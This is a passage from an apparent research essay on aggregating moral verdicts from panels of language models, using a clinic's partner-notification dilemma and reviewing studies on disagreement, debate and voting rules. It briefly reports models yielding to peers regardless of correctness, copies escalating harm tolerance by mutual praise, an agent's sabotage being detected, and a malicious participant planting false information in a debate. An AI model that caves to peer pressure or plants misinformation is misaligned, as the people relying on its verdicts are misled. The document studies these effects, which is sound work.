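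### Ask how each model reads the rule

The best evidence that unclear instructions make models disagree comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. One request asks for a paragraph that promises a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. They gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 such requests.

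Zhang and colleagues then scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. For each value, they calculated the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores, which measures their spread, and took the larger of the two as the disagreement on that request. If half the models scored 6 and the other half scored 3, the standard deviation would be 1.5, their threshold for high disagreement.

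They then compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. Three models decided by majority whether each answer complied. All five answers failed, or were too ambiguous to pass, on 0.7% of the requests with low disagreement and 9.7% of those with high disagreement.

If five models give different answers and every answer breaks the rules, complying may be impossible. Zhang and colleagues found examples of this. One principle requires a model to assume that the user has good intentions, and others restrict information that could do harm, so helping a possible researcher breaks the restrictions and refusing breaks the first principle. Disagreement shows where to look for a faulty instruction, but an acceptable answer usually still exists, since at least one OpenAI model's answer passed on about 90% of the high-disagreement requests.

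The evaluators also disagreed, which makes the 9.7% figure less reliable. If one evaluator's objection had been enough to fail an answer, the figure would have been 49.4%. Any two evaluators agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories is not factually accurate. Both had read the curriculum correctly, but they differed on whether a rule about accuracy covers omissions. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a similar result from another study, in which interpreters of the same written principles for an AI system agreed only 73% of the time.

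A model's verdict alone doesn't show how the model interpreted the key terms. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a judge who asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word has several reasonable meanings, and an answer that gives only one can look like plain fact and hide the others, even though the dispute may depend on them. Before asking for a verdict, the clinic should ask each model how it interprets the key terms and what else they could mean. It can then specify one meaning and ask for the verdict again.

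The clinic asked its panel to score "moral acceptability". Suppose model 5 took this to mean compliance with the clinic's confidentiality policy, which forbids disclosure without consent, and therefore gave D a 0. The clinic rewrites the instruction to say that the law and its policy permit all three options, and asks which would be right. Model 5 now gives D 35. Its first interpretation was reasonable, since a clinic might well want its agent to follow the policy, and the original instruction didn't specify whether to score compliance or what would be right.

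*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two remedies from American law. One is to keep rewriting a rule until different readers apply it consistently. The other is to give standing instructions on how to read rules, like those courts use. Both made models' judgements more consistent in early tests, but models can agree on a wrong interpretation.

Han and Kim (2026) tested for this problem in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They took the scoring guides for news summaries, medical conversations and general chat, found the clauses on which five judge models disagreed most, and had one of the five rewrite them. On the summaries, the judges' agreement rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Rewriting other clauses had almost no effect, so the clauses with the most disagreement were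 the unclear ones. But the judges came no closer to human experts' ratings, and the rewriting made no clear difference on the medical conversations or general chat.

None of these were moral tasks, but the division of labour they suggest would suit the clinic. The panel can find the unclear clause, and a person with authority over the policy should decide what it means.

### Hold the facts and the rule fixed

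A disagreement that survives these tests may be a moral one. To isolate it, a designer needs a case in which the duties really conflict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a formal check for this. The check represents the situation and two duties as logical statements, and a program tests whether an agent in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidate dilemmas from classic literature, 156 passed.

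The clinic's case would not pass as it stands. The partner should learn of the risk, and the clinic should not reveal what the patient said. Both duties can be fulfilled if the patient tells the partner, and P gives the patient time to do so. The duties conflict only if the patient is certain never to tell. So D and P could still disagree partly about the facts, because they may differ on how likely the patient is to tell.

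The clinic can deal with this by stating the chance in the description, say one in three, and then varying how long the partner has to wait. Suppose models 1 and 2 prefer D whenever the wait is longer than 12 hours, while models 4 and 5 prefer P for waits of up to a week. The models now have the same facts and instructions, but they still differ on how much risk to the partner is worth accepting for the patient's sake, and more information about this patient wouldn't settle that.

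| Model | First scores for D, P, W | Scores after the tests | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 70, 60, 20 | 70, 60, 20 | None |
| 3 | 70, 60, 20 | 65, 63, 20 | Average of ten runs |
| 4 | 5, 80, 50 | 40, 80, 50 | The notice is unnamed |
| 5 | 0, 80, 50 | 35, 80, 50 | The policy permits D |

The moral disagreement is much milder than it seemed from the original scores. No model now gives D less than 35, so the veto for scores under 10 would no longer block it. The original veto came from one wrong guess about a notice and one misreading of an instruction. The mean score for D rises from 43 to 56, though P still leads with 69.

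Asking the models which ethical theory they follow would be quicker, but the answers are unreliable. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told three fairly small models to reason from a given theory, such as utilitarianism, and then asked about the same situation in several ways. Depending on the theory and the scenario, up to 78% of the comparisons between a model's answers contained a contradiction. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) had five newer models name the theory behind each verdict. Switching on the models' reasoning mode changed the named theory in 9% to 19% of scenarios but the verdict in only 1% to 9%. The stakes at which a model changes its verdict are better evidence of its priorities than the theory it names.

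### What a split reveals about the case

Madur's main experiment offers some evidence that models split on the cases that people find hard. It compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on 100 moral scenarios. Overall agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.78. All five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios, and alpha on the other 21 was only 0.08. That contrast is partly automatic, because Madur picked out those 21 because the models had split on them. The scenarios themselves are more interesting, since they included pushing a person off a footbridge to save others, torture to find a ticking bomb, and autonomous weapons, all of which philosophers have argued about for years.

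Reasoning narrowed the disagreement on these 21 scenarios. Five models make ten pairs, and the average number of pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. The overall increase wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Madur made. Reasoning also created a dissenter on four scenarios that had been unanimous. Madur wrote all 100 scenarios alone, in English, and no independent ethicists checked them. The study is too small to show that reasoning reliably reduces moral disagreement, let alone that it improves the verdicts.

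Mitsuyama and colleagues' results are less encouraging for using splits to find hard cases. They wrote 60 medical dilemmas, each asking a yes-or-no question about a proposed action, and put each one three times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B. Three researchers had rated each case for difficulty. The models split on 9 of the 17 easy cases, 14 of the 34 medium ones and 4 of the 8 hard ones, so splits were about as common on easy cases as on hard ones. The numbers are small, and none of the three researchers was a trained ethicist, so the ratings may be unreliable.

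Llama-3-8B, by far the weakest of the five models, caused much of the disagreement. It answered yes 16.7% of the time, compared with 38.9% to 44.4% for the others. Of the 27 splits, 19 were four to one, and Llama-3-8B was the lone dissenter in 13 of those. Without it, the panel would have split on 14 cases. Madur's averages imply that about 15 of 21 splits were four to one, almost the same proportion as 19 of 27.

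When the models split four to one, the clinic should therefore check the dissenter's record before reopening the case. If a model votes against most proposals, its vote against this one carries little information. A dissent from a model that usually agrees with the others is more likely to reflect something in the case, and the clinic should read that model's reasons even if it will be outvoted.

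### Why agreement proves less

Agreement is a weaker sign of correctness than people tend to assume, and the clearest measurements come from factual tasks. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students gave three OpenAI models graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics problems, asking each question 50 times. Ding compared how often a model repeated its most common answer with whether that answer was right. The correlation ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59 across the tests.

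GPT-4.1, the most capable of the three, was the most misleading. In 77% of the tests on science questions, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. In a smaller check with three newer Claude models, between 20% and 43% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. Models from different companies also tended to choose the same wrong answer, consistent with the correlated errors in the previous section. Some of the apparent confidence came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content in only 56% of cases.

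Ding did find agreement useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers had converged used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy. If model 4 gives the clinic ten identical verdicts, an eleventh would be a waste of money, but the agreement doesn't mean that model 4 is right.

Ding's test requires an agreed answer key, so researchers can't repeat it on moral questions that lack one. They can still check whether judges who give the same verdict do so for the same reasons. In Mitsuyama and colleagues' study, two investigators compared the models' explanations in seven cases where every model had said no, and found that the main justifications differed materially in two.

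In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on 500 items from ETHICS. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% to 89% of items. Kim and Flanigan's older models did far worse on the same dataset, although Machidon and colleagues had selected their items for clarity. But the models and the people differed in their reasons. In one item, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth gives the excuse that they stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people chose "irrelevant" as the reason, since a stolen car has nothing to do with the toll, while every model chose "morally wrong".

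This pattern was common in the items about duties and excuses. People most often gave "irrelevant" as their reason, at 38%, whereas the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because people also differed from each other. When annotators could choose several moral principles for an item of this kind, the overlap between two people's choices averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overlap between a person's and a model's averaged 0.24. The models overlapped much more with each other, at 0.48. A panel of leading models will tend to agree on reasons as well as verdicts, so its agreement may look more impressive than it is.

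Models that agree on one case for different reasons may disagree when the case changes. Suppose models 4 and 5 both prefer P, one because the patient deserves a chance to tell the partner and the other because an immediate notice might put the patient in danger. They will disagree about a patient who has already had several chances, and a clinic that records only the verdicts will have no warning of this.

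Model agreement can also hide disagreement among people. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas, with commenters' verdicts, from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. The models' verdicts were close to people's where people mostly agreed. On the dilemmas that most evenly divided people, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from a pool of several models differed from the human share by about 30 percentage points. Individual models often gave almost the same verdict every time. Their explanations also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. The models' ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common.

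If the clinic wants to treat conflicting views fairly, it would need to ask patients and their partners, because a unanimous panel doesn't show that there are no conflicting views.

### When a split should change the decision

A disagreement should affect the decision if it survives the tests and the competing verdicts lead to different actions. The models' scores for saying nothing (W) range from 20 to 50, which is a real disagreement, but every model scores W below P, so the clinic can rule out W without resolving that disagreement. The disagreement between D and P survives the tests and leads to different actions, so the clinic needs a rule for combining the verdicts or a person to decide.

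If the split disappears when the clinic asks again, the clinic needed only a larger sample. If it disappears when the clinic supplies a fact or clarifies a term, the clinic should discard the earlier verdicts instead of averaging them with the new ones, because the models were answering a different question. If the split persists after all this, the clinic should stop rewording the instruction, because rewording it until the models agree only hides the disagreement.

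Most of these tests cost very little. Han and Kim paid about $237 for roughly 130,000 short judgements, and at that rate running five models ten times each would cost about nine cents. Longer answers with reasoning would cost more, but time is likely to be the tighter limit for the clinic. The agent can rerun the case in seconds, but asking a doctor how an infection spreads or a manager what the policy means could take hours, and the default action applies in the meantime.

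Unanimous verdicts are also worth testing occasionally, because a false assumption shared by all the models won't make them disagree. The clinic could change a fact that ought to matter, for example by replacing the serious infection with a trivial one. If all five models still give the verdict that the partner must know at once, they are probably not responding to the risk, and their agreement on the original case should carry little weight.

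## Letting the models discuss the case first

After the clinic's tests, three models still prefer telling the partner now (D) and two prefer giving the patient 48 hours (P). So far the verdicts have been sealed, so no model has seen what the others wrote. The clinic could instead let the models read one another's reasons and answer again.

Some verdicts rest on mistakes that another judge would notice. Discussion gives the models a chance to correct these mistakes, while a vote counts the verdicts as they stand. A discussion would probably have exposed model 4's wrong guess about the notice, since models 1, 2 and 3 had assumed the opposite. Discussion can also correct a bad argument. For example, a model might mark P down as if it ruled out ever telling the partner, when the clinic could still do so after 48 hours.

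On tasks with a checkable answer, different models can improve one another's judgements through discussion. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, gave several tasks to trios of small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In one, the models estimated how many disks a jar contained. Each model answered privately, exchanged short messages with the others for up to ten rounds, then answered privately again. The average error, measured as a squared difference on a logarithmic scale, was 0.195 for the average of a trio's first answers and 0.164 for the number the trio agreed on. The error of individual models fell from 0.230 to 0.159 after the discussion. Showing the models one another's numbers without a discussion helped less, and trios of identical models did not improve through discussion.

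After discussion, the trios also did better at rating research papers and at spotting sabotage by an AI agent. But in all these tasks the researchers could compare the answers with a count, a known fact or a human decision. When a model changes its answer about confidentiality, it is much harder to tell whether the change corrected a mistake.

### What discussion does to moral verdicts

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and five open models on well-known moral dilemmas. The models rated how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for a greater total benefit, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the solo condition, a model answered alone. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model were told to work towards a consensus. They discussed the dilemma for six rounds, and then each gave a final rating in private.

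Groups were more willing to accept direct harm than models were alone. In "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, the shift was 0.594 on the log-odds scale, so the odds of a rating above any given point were about 1.8 times as high in a group. For example, a model that rated such an act 5 or higher 30% of the time when alone would do so about 44% of the time after a discussion. In "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm is less direct, such as flipping a switch, ratings did not change significantly. Pairs and trios shifted by similar amounts overall, though GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in trios.

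Every group consisted of copies of one model, so averaging their opinions would have left them, on average, where they began. The shift therefore can't be a compromise between different starting views. One transcript that Keshmirian and colleagues published suggests that the copies instead encourage each other to raise their scores. In it, two copies discuss a parent who must hand over one child to a murderous doctor or lose both. Their scores for handing over one child climb from 2 to 6 over twelve messages, and one of them then gives a 7 in private. No new information about the case comes up, but each copy praises the other's last message and treats the other's higher score as a reason to raise its own. This is only one example, and the solo models answered just once, so writing for six rounds might change a verdict even without a partner.

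Groups of people also become more accepting of such harm. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a study that attributes this shift entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences. The models' shifts had more varied causes. GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting of rule-breaking when the benefit was large, while Llama 3.3 groups became more accepting even of some actions that led to the worst overall outcome.

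Keshmirian and colleagues also suggest that some groups became more impartial, meaning they weighed the interests of strangers and of people close to them more equally. Their figures for individual models don't fit this well, because the estimates for impartial concern were negative in five of the six models. Willingness to harm someone as a means to an end rose significantly in five of the six. Greater attention to consequences might count as better reasoning, but a tolerance for harm that grows as copies of one model agree with each other is harder to defend.

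It is unclear how this would affect the clinic's panel. D breaks a confidence to protect someone else, which resembles the acts that the groups came to accept. But sending a notice is much less direct than pushing someone, and the groups' judgments did not shift on the impersonal dilemmas.

Discussion can also move a panel of different models away from human judgments. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five models from different developers vote privately on 1,000 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine website and then debate for up to five rounds. The models ended up agreeing unanimously on 94.7% of the dilemmas. The researchers measured how strongly each feature of a dilemma, such as whether the potential victims were people or animals, affected the models' choices, and compared this with its effect on the choices of the website's human visitors. The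 average gap between models and people grew from 0.209 in the private votes to 0.315 in the final decisions.

Most of the drift came from the models turning moderate preferences into near-absolute rules. Before the debate, the models' combined preference for saving people over animals was within 0.03 of the public's. Afterwards the gap was 0.37, because the models saved the people almost every time. On dilemmas about age and gender, where they took longer to agree, the debate brought them slightly closer to the public.

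Todorov and colleagues decline to call the final decisions morally worse, since public opinion doesn't determine what is right. The public's choices also came from individuals who had not discussed the dilemmas, and discussion might have shifted the choices of human groups too. But a clinic that picked its models because their private verdicts resembled its patients' views could lose that resemblance by letting the models discuss cases first.

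### Who gives way

Changing one's mind is reasonable if the other side has the better argument, but Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) show in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* that much also depends on the model and on who speaks first. They chose 1,000 everyday disputes from the Reddit forum they had used before, taking those on which commenters disagreed most. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash up to four rounds to agree on who was to blame.

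In one format, two models answered at the same time and then read each other's verdict and explanation before answering again. The models differed greatly in how often they revised their first verdict:

| Pair | First model revised | Second model revised | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 3.1% | 28.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.6% | 41.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 34.1% | 33.3% | 11.5% |

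GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed but reached the same verdict in 290 disputes. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates with Gemini, so in at least 284 of the 290, only Gemini changed its verdict. Final verdicts in GPT-4.1's debates therefore largely followed its initial leanings, and it had initially cleared the person who posted the dispute far more often than the other two models had.

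GPT-4.1 might have had better arguments, but its behaviour when the models answered in turn makes this doubtful. In that format, the second model could read the first's answer before giving any verdict. GPT-4.1 hardly ever gave up a verdict of its own, but it readily adopted one that Claude had already given. When Claude went first, nearly 90% of the debates ended in agreement in the first round, compared with only about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. When the two answered at the same time, their first verdicts matched in 66% of disputes.

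Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated separately how strongly models stick to their own verdicts and how strongly they follow earlier speakers. Having already given a verdict multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving it again by 8.3, compared with 4.4 for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini. Each earlier speaker who backed a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 9.2, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, which hardly reacted to earlier speakers.

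The models' reasons also converged when their verdicts did. A separate model listed up to five values behind each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the two models' values grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached agreement. Persuasion may explain this, but a model that adopts a verdict for some other reason will probably also adopt the usual justification for it, which would increase the overlap too.

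So a model that rarely changes its answer can determine the outcome of a discussion without a better argument, and so can a model that answers first. Different instructions may not solve the problem. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models that reaching consensus mattered as much as being correct, all three revised their answers more often, but GPT-4.1 still did so least often. These models are now old, and the researchers ran each debate only once, so a clinic would need to measure how readily its own models change their answers during a debate.

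### Agreement after discussion is a weaker guide

When models judge a case separately, disagreement between them is a useful warning that the case needs a closer look. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this warning is still useful after a discussion. Three copies of a model, each in a different specialist role, separately answered medical exam questions in English and Vietnamese. Each then read a short summary of all three analyses and answered again. In one version, three different models took the roles.

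Low agreement among the models was a better warning of a wrong answer before consultation than after it. When a random question the system got wrong was paired with a random one it got right, the wrong answer had less agreement 62% to 69% of the time in the votes before consultation and 54% to 57% in those after it. These figures count ties as half, and chance would give 50%.

| | One model in three roles, US exam: before | After | Three different models, Vietnamese exam: before | After |
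|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 81.2% | 96.8% | 39.6% | 78.9% |
| Unanimous answers that were right | 89.9% | 84.5% | 86.3% | 73.5% |
| Questions with a unanimous wrong answer | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 20.9% |
| Wrong answer came with less agreement | 69.2% | 54.3% | 68.1% | 57.4% |

Lone dissenters gave way almost regardless of whether they were right. When the votes split two to one, the dissenter switched to the majority's answer in 59% to 72% of cases if correct and 63% to 78% if wrong. Nguyen and colleagues then simulated only the mistaken dissenters switching. The models would have agreed just as often, but the warning would have kept most of its value, at 61% to 68%. The damage thus came from correct dissenters giving way too, not from convergence itself.

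Unanimous results after consultation therefore include both questions on which the models agreed from the start and questions on which they first disagreed. On the US exam, the final answer was right 81% to 94% of the time when the models had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time when they had first split two to one. Anyone who sees only the final vote can't tell which happened. According to Nguyen and colleagues, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) had found something similar in a medical system whose models continued for up to eight rounds until they agreed. First-round agreement helped to identify errors, and final agreement was close to useless. Part of that result follows from the design, since a system that stops when its models agree ends with a unanimous vote on nearly every question.

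Extending this result to ethics is an inference, because the measurement requires questions with known answers. The models were also fairly small, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering. But dissenters also gave way in moral debates in Todorov and colleagues' study, where starting in the minority multiplied a model's odds of changing its vote by about 27. If dissenters yield as indiscriminately on moral questions as on medical ones, the models on a unanimous panel may have stopped expressing their disagreement without resolving it.

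Discussion can also lead models to leave out important facts. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the details of 710 contested moral disputes among several copies of a model and tracked which important facts still appeared in their answers. After three rounds, GPT-4.1's answers had dropped between 53% and 65% of these facts, depending on which copies could read which messages. Answers from Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 had dropped about 22%. A model may leave out a fact that it still takes into account, so these figures probably overstate the loss. But a person who read only the final messages would miss much of the case.

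### A protocol that keeps the first verdicts

These results suggest a way to get the benefits of discussion without losing the evidence in the sealed verdicts. No study has tested the whole procedure, so the support for it comes from evidence for each step.

1. Record a sealed verdict from every model, with its scores, its reasons and the facts it relied on. Later verdicts can all reflect the influence of other models, and nobody can reconstruct the originals afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues point to a precedent in the Delphi method, in which organisers collect experts' judgements independently before giving them any feedback.

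2. Send all the reasons to all the models at the same time, along with the full case description. This removes the advantage of speaking first and keeps the facts in view. The clinic should leave out the scores, the vote count and the models' names, because Kim and Flanigan found that a bare claim about what most people think could overturn a moral verdict. This will help only so far, since a model's reasons usually reveal its verdict. One exchange is a sensible limit, because Wan and colleagues' models dropped more facts with every round.

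3. Ask for a second verdict in private, and have any model that changes its mind name the fact or argument responsible. The instructions shouldn't ask for consensus. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* (2026), requiring a panel of AI judges to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%, while discussion without that requirement made no significant difference.

4. Test whatever changed a model's mind. If it was a fact, somebody should check it, add it to the description and collect new sealed verdicts in fresh conversations. The check matters because Wan and colleagues found that a single malicious participant could plant false information in a discussion. If it was an argument, the clinic can show it to fresh copies of the models together with the best reply to it. A good argument should still work on a model that doesn't know how the others voted.

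5. Keep every dissent, including those that a model later abandoned. In Todorov and colleagues' study, the Qwen model's private votes were the closest to the public's, but it also changed its vote most often and ended up no closer than the rest. Anyone who takes over the case should be able to read the strongest objection as the model first wrote it.

6. Base escalation on the sealed verdicts. If a three-to-two split becomes unanimous during the discussion, the clinic should still treat it as a three-to-two split when deciding whether to involve a human. How large a split should trigger this is a separate question. The exception is a case that produced a new fact in step 4, where the new sealed verdicts replace the old ones.

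The sealed verdicts should also be the ones that go into the vote, because there is no good evidence that discussion improves moral verdicts. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' models gave better answers after talking, but their tasks had answers that could be checked. A real improvement still reaches the vote through Step 4, because a correction that works in a fresh conversation will change the new sealed verdicts.

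Suppose the clinic's models exchange reasons and all five then put P first. Model 3's reason is that the clinic can still notify the partner after 48 hours. The only reason in the answers from Models 1 and 2 is that the others have raised serious concerns. The clinic adds the point about notifying later to its description and asks all five models again in new conversations. Their scores are almost the same as before the discussion. The unanimity came from the discussion, so the panel is still split three to two.

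### When discussion is worth its cost

Routine discussion is hard to justify. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, consultation used 1.4 to 2.1 times as much text as asking one model the same question five times and taking its most common answer, and it was never clearly more accurate. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that discussion used up to 2.5 times the resources on question-answering tasks and gave worse results, even where the models disagreed most. The benchmark did not include the strongest models of its time, which may discuss more productively.

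If the sealed verdicts are unanimous, the clinic can usually skip the discussion. Nguyen and colleagues found that stopping at that point kept accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the full procedure and cut the average number of model calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7. Models that all agree are also unlikely to object to one another.

Discussion is more promising when the models initially disagree, but its results are modest there too. On the medical questions that first split the models two to one, at least one of the three analyses contained the right answer in 69% to 93% of cases, yet the final answer was about as accurate as the original majority. The models could have done better with the analyses they had, but mostly didn't. This is another reason to use discussion to find points to check, and to have someone outside the discussion check them.

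Discussion is most useful when the models come from different families and one of them may have missed a fact, an option or a consequence. It is much less useful when a split has persisted through the tests of facts and wording, as the clinic's has, because more rounds would mainly show which models change their answers first. Discussion also takes time, but only minutes, and in the clinic's case the default action applies in the meantime.

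## Counting votes

After the tests and the exchange of reasons, the clinic still has three sealed verdicts for telling the partner now (D) and two for giving the patient 48 hours (P). Whether three votes out of five should decide the choice depends on what the clinic thinks a majority establishes. The count can also change if the clinic restores saying nothing (W) as an option, or if the models vote on reasons as well as actions.

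### Two options

With only D and P on the ballot, majority rule has a well-known defence. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote, so two models could swap votes without changing it.
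- Neutrality: the rule treats the options alike, so if every model switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: a vote that moves towards an option never hurts it, and breaks the tie if there was one.

The theorem is useful as a checklist because every rule other than majority rule breaks at least one of its conditions. A designer who prefers another rule should be able to say which condition doesn't apply. The theorem doesn't show that majorities tend to be right, which is the subject of the jury theorem.

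Universal domain is hard to reject, because the agent must act whatever the votes are. Anonymity is easier to give up. The clinic has already considered giving near-copies one vote between them and giving a model with a good medical record extra weight on medical questions, and there are good reasons for both, though each would break anonymity. Baum and Slavkovik doubt the condition even for human voters, since people's backgrounds and experience shape their moral views and may sometimes entitle them to priority.

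Positive responsiveness fails if the clinic requires four votes for either option and otherwise hands the case to a human, because two votes for D and three votes for D then both send the case to a human. The rule looks sensible when the third vote for D comes from model 3, which put D first in only six of ten runs.

Ethical choices are most likely to break the neutrality condition. Neutrality makes sense if the two mistakes are equally bad, but often they aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a jury, where a presumption of innocence can justify requiring more votes to convict than to acquit. If wrongly acting is worse than wrongly refraining, the same reasoning supports requiring a supermajority to act.

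How large a supermajority depends on how much worse. Suppose that five judges err independently and each is right 70% of the time, whether or not the action is acceptable:

| Votes needed to act | Unacceptable actions allowed (false permissions) | Acceptable actions blocked (false blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 47.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 83.2% |

Requiring four votes instead of three to permit an action prevents about 13 false permissions per 100 unacceptable actions and causes about 31 false blocks per 100 acceptable ones. If the panel sees equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions, the four-vote rule is worthwhile when a false permission is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false block. Unanimity is worthwhile only when a false permission is more than about 13 times as bad.

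Shared errors make this tradeoff worse. In the earlier example where 40% of cases misled all the models, requiring a fourth vote would cut false permissions only from 33.5% to 21.1%, because a case that misleads three models usually misleads a fourth.

One argument for requiring four votes for D is that the clinic can't take back a notice to the partner, but can still send one after 48 hours. But an infection can't be undone either, so the argument depends on how accurately the clinic has estimated the risk during those two days. If the clinic does require four votes, D falls one short and P goes ahead.

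The presumption should protect the option whose wrongful rejection would do more harm, which may not be inaction. In the version of the clinic example where software sends notices every evening, requiring a supermajority to "intervene" would protect D. Language models also tend to favour inaction, as Lee and colleagues found, so requiring a supermajority to act may add caution to votes that are already somewhat cautious.

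### Three or more options

May's theorem covers two options, and majority rule can fail to produce any winner when there are three. Imagine a smaller panel with these rankings:

| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | P | W |
| B | P | W | D |
| C | W | D | P |

Model C ranks saying nothing first and the deadline last, because a deadline puts pressure on the patient and leaves the partner exposed for two more days. All three models' rankings are reasonable. But two of the three rank D above P, two rank P above W, and two rank W above D, so whichever option the clinic chooses, a majority ranks another option above it. Condorcet described cycles like this in the same 1785 work as his jury theorem.

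A system could hide the cycle by comparing two options and then comparing the winner with the third. If it starts with D against P, D wins and then loses to W. If it starts with P against W, the final winner is D, and if it starts with W against D, the final winner is P. The option that joins last always wins, so whoever set the order of comparison in the agent's code has determined the action, probably without knowing it.

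Cycles are uncommon in small panels. Three models can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of those, or about 6%, produce a cycle. Models that tend to agree will produce fewer. The clinic's panel has no cycle. D beats both P and W by three to two, and P beats W unanimously. D is therefore a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head to head.

The economists Dasgupta and Maskin give a reason to take such a winner seriously. They prove that, on any range of preferences where some voting rule can meet a list of standard requirements, majority rule is the only one that does. The requirements include anonymity, neutrality and resistance to strategic voting. The result leaves open what to do when preferences vary so widely that majority preferences can cycle.

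Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, shows that with at least two voters and three options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of five conditions. The rule must accept any combination of individual rankings. It must return a collective ranking that contains no cycles. If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place that option higher. The collective order of any two options must depend only on how the voters order those two. No single voter may dictate the result.

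Comparing options by majority meets all of these conditions except the ban on cycles. Always following the same model meets all of them except the ban on dictators. Among people, the ban on dictators protects the other voters from domination. A clinic that always followed its most accurate model would lose any useful information from the other four, but it is hard to see how this would wrong those models. The case for the ban is therefore weaker for a panel of AI models than for an electorate.

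Borda points avoid cycles by giving up the condition about pairs, which theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. With m options, a model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second and so on down to 0. The clinic's tests changed several scores but no model's ranking, so the totals are the same as at the start:

| Option | Models 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Models 4 and 5 (each) | Total with W listed | Total without W |
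|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| P | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| W | 0 | 1 | 2 | not listed |

Removing W from the list changes the winner from P to D, even though no model changes how it ranks those two. W could not have won, because all five models rank it below P, but it affects the result because models 4 and 5 rank it between P and D. Those two models therefore each give P a two-point lead over D, while models 1, 2 and 3 each give D a one-point lead over P.

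The clinic earlier ruled out W (say nothing) because every model scored it below P (wait 48 hours). It tells the partner now if it removes W before adding up the points, but waits 48 hours if it removes W afterwards. Splitting W into "say nothing" and "say nothing but make a note in the chart" has the opposite effect from removing it. If every model ranks the two next to each other, P's lead grows from one point to three.

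W's position does carry some information about strength of preference, as a defender of Borda points could argue. Models 4 and 5 rank D below silence, and a rule that compares only D with P discards that information. But the number of options that happen to fall between P and D is a poor measure of strength, as the chart-note trick shows. The models' scores measure it more directly. They also avoid Arrow's theorem, which concerns rankings, though only if a point means the same thing for each model.

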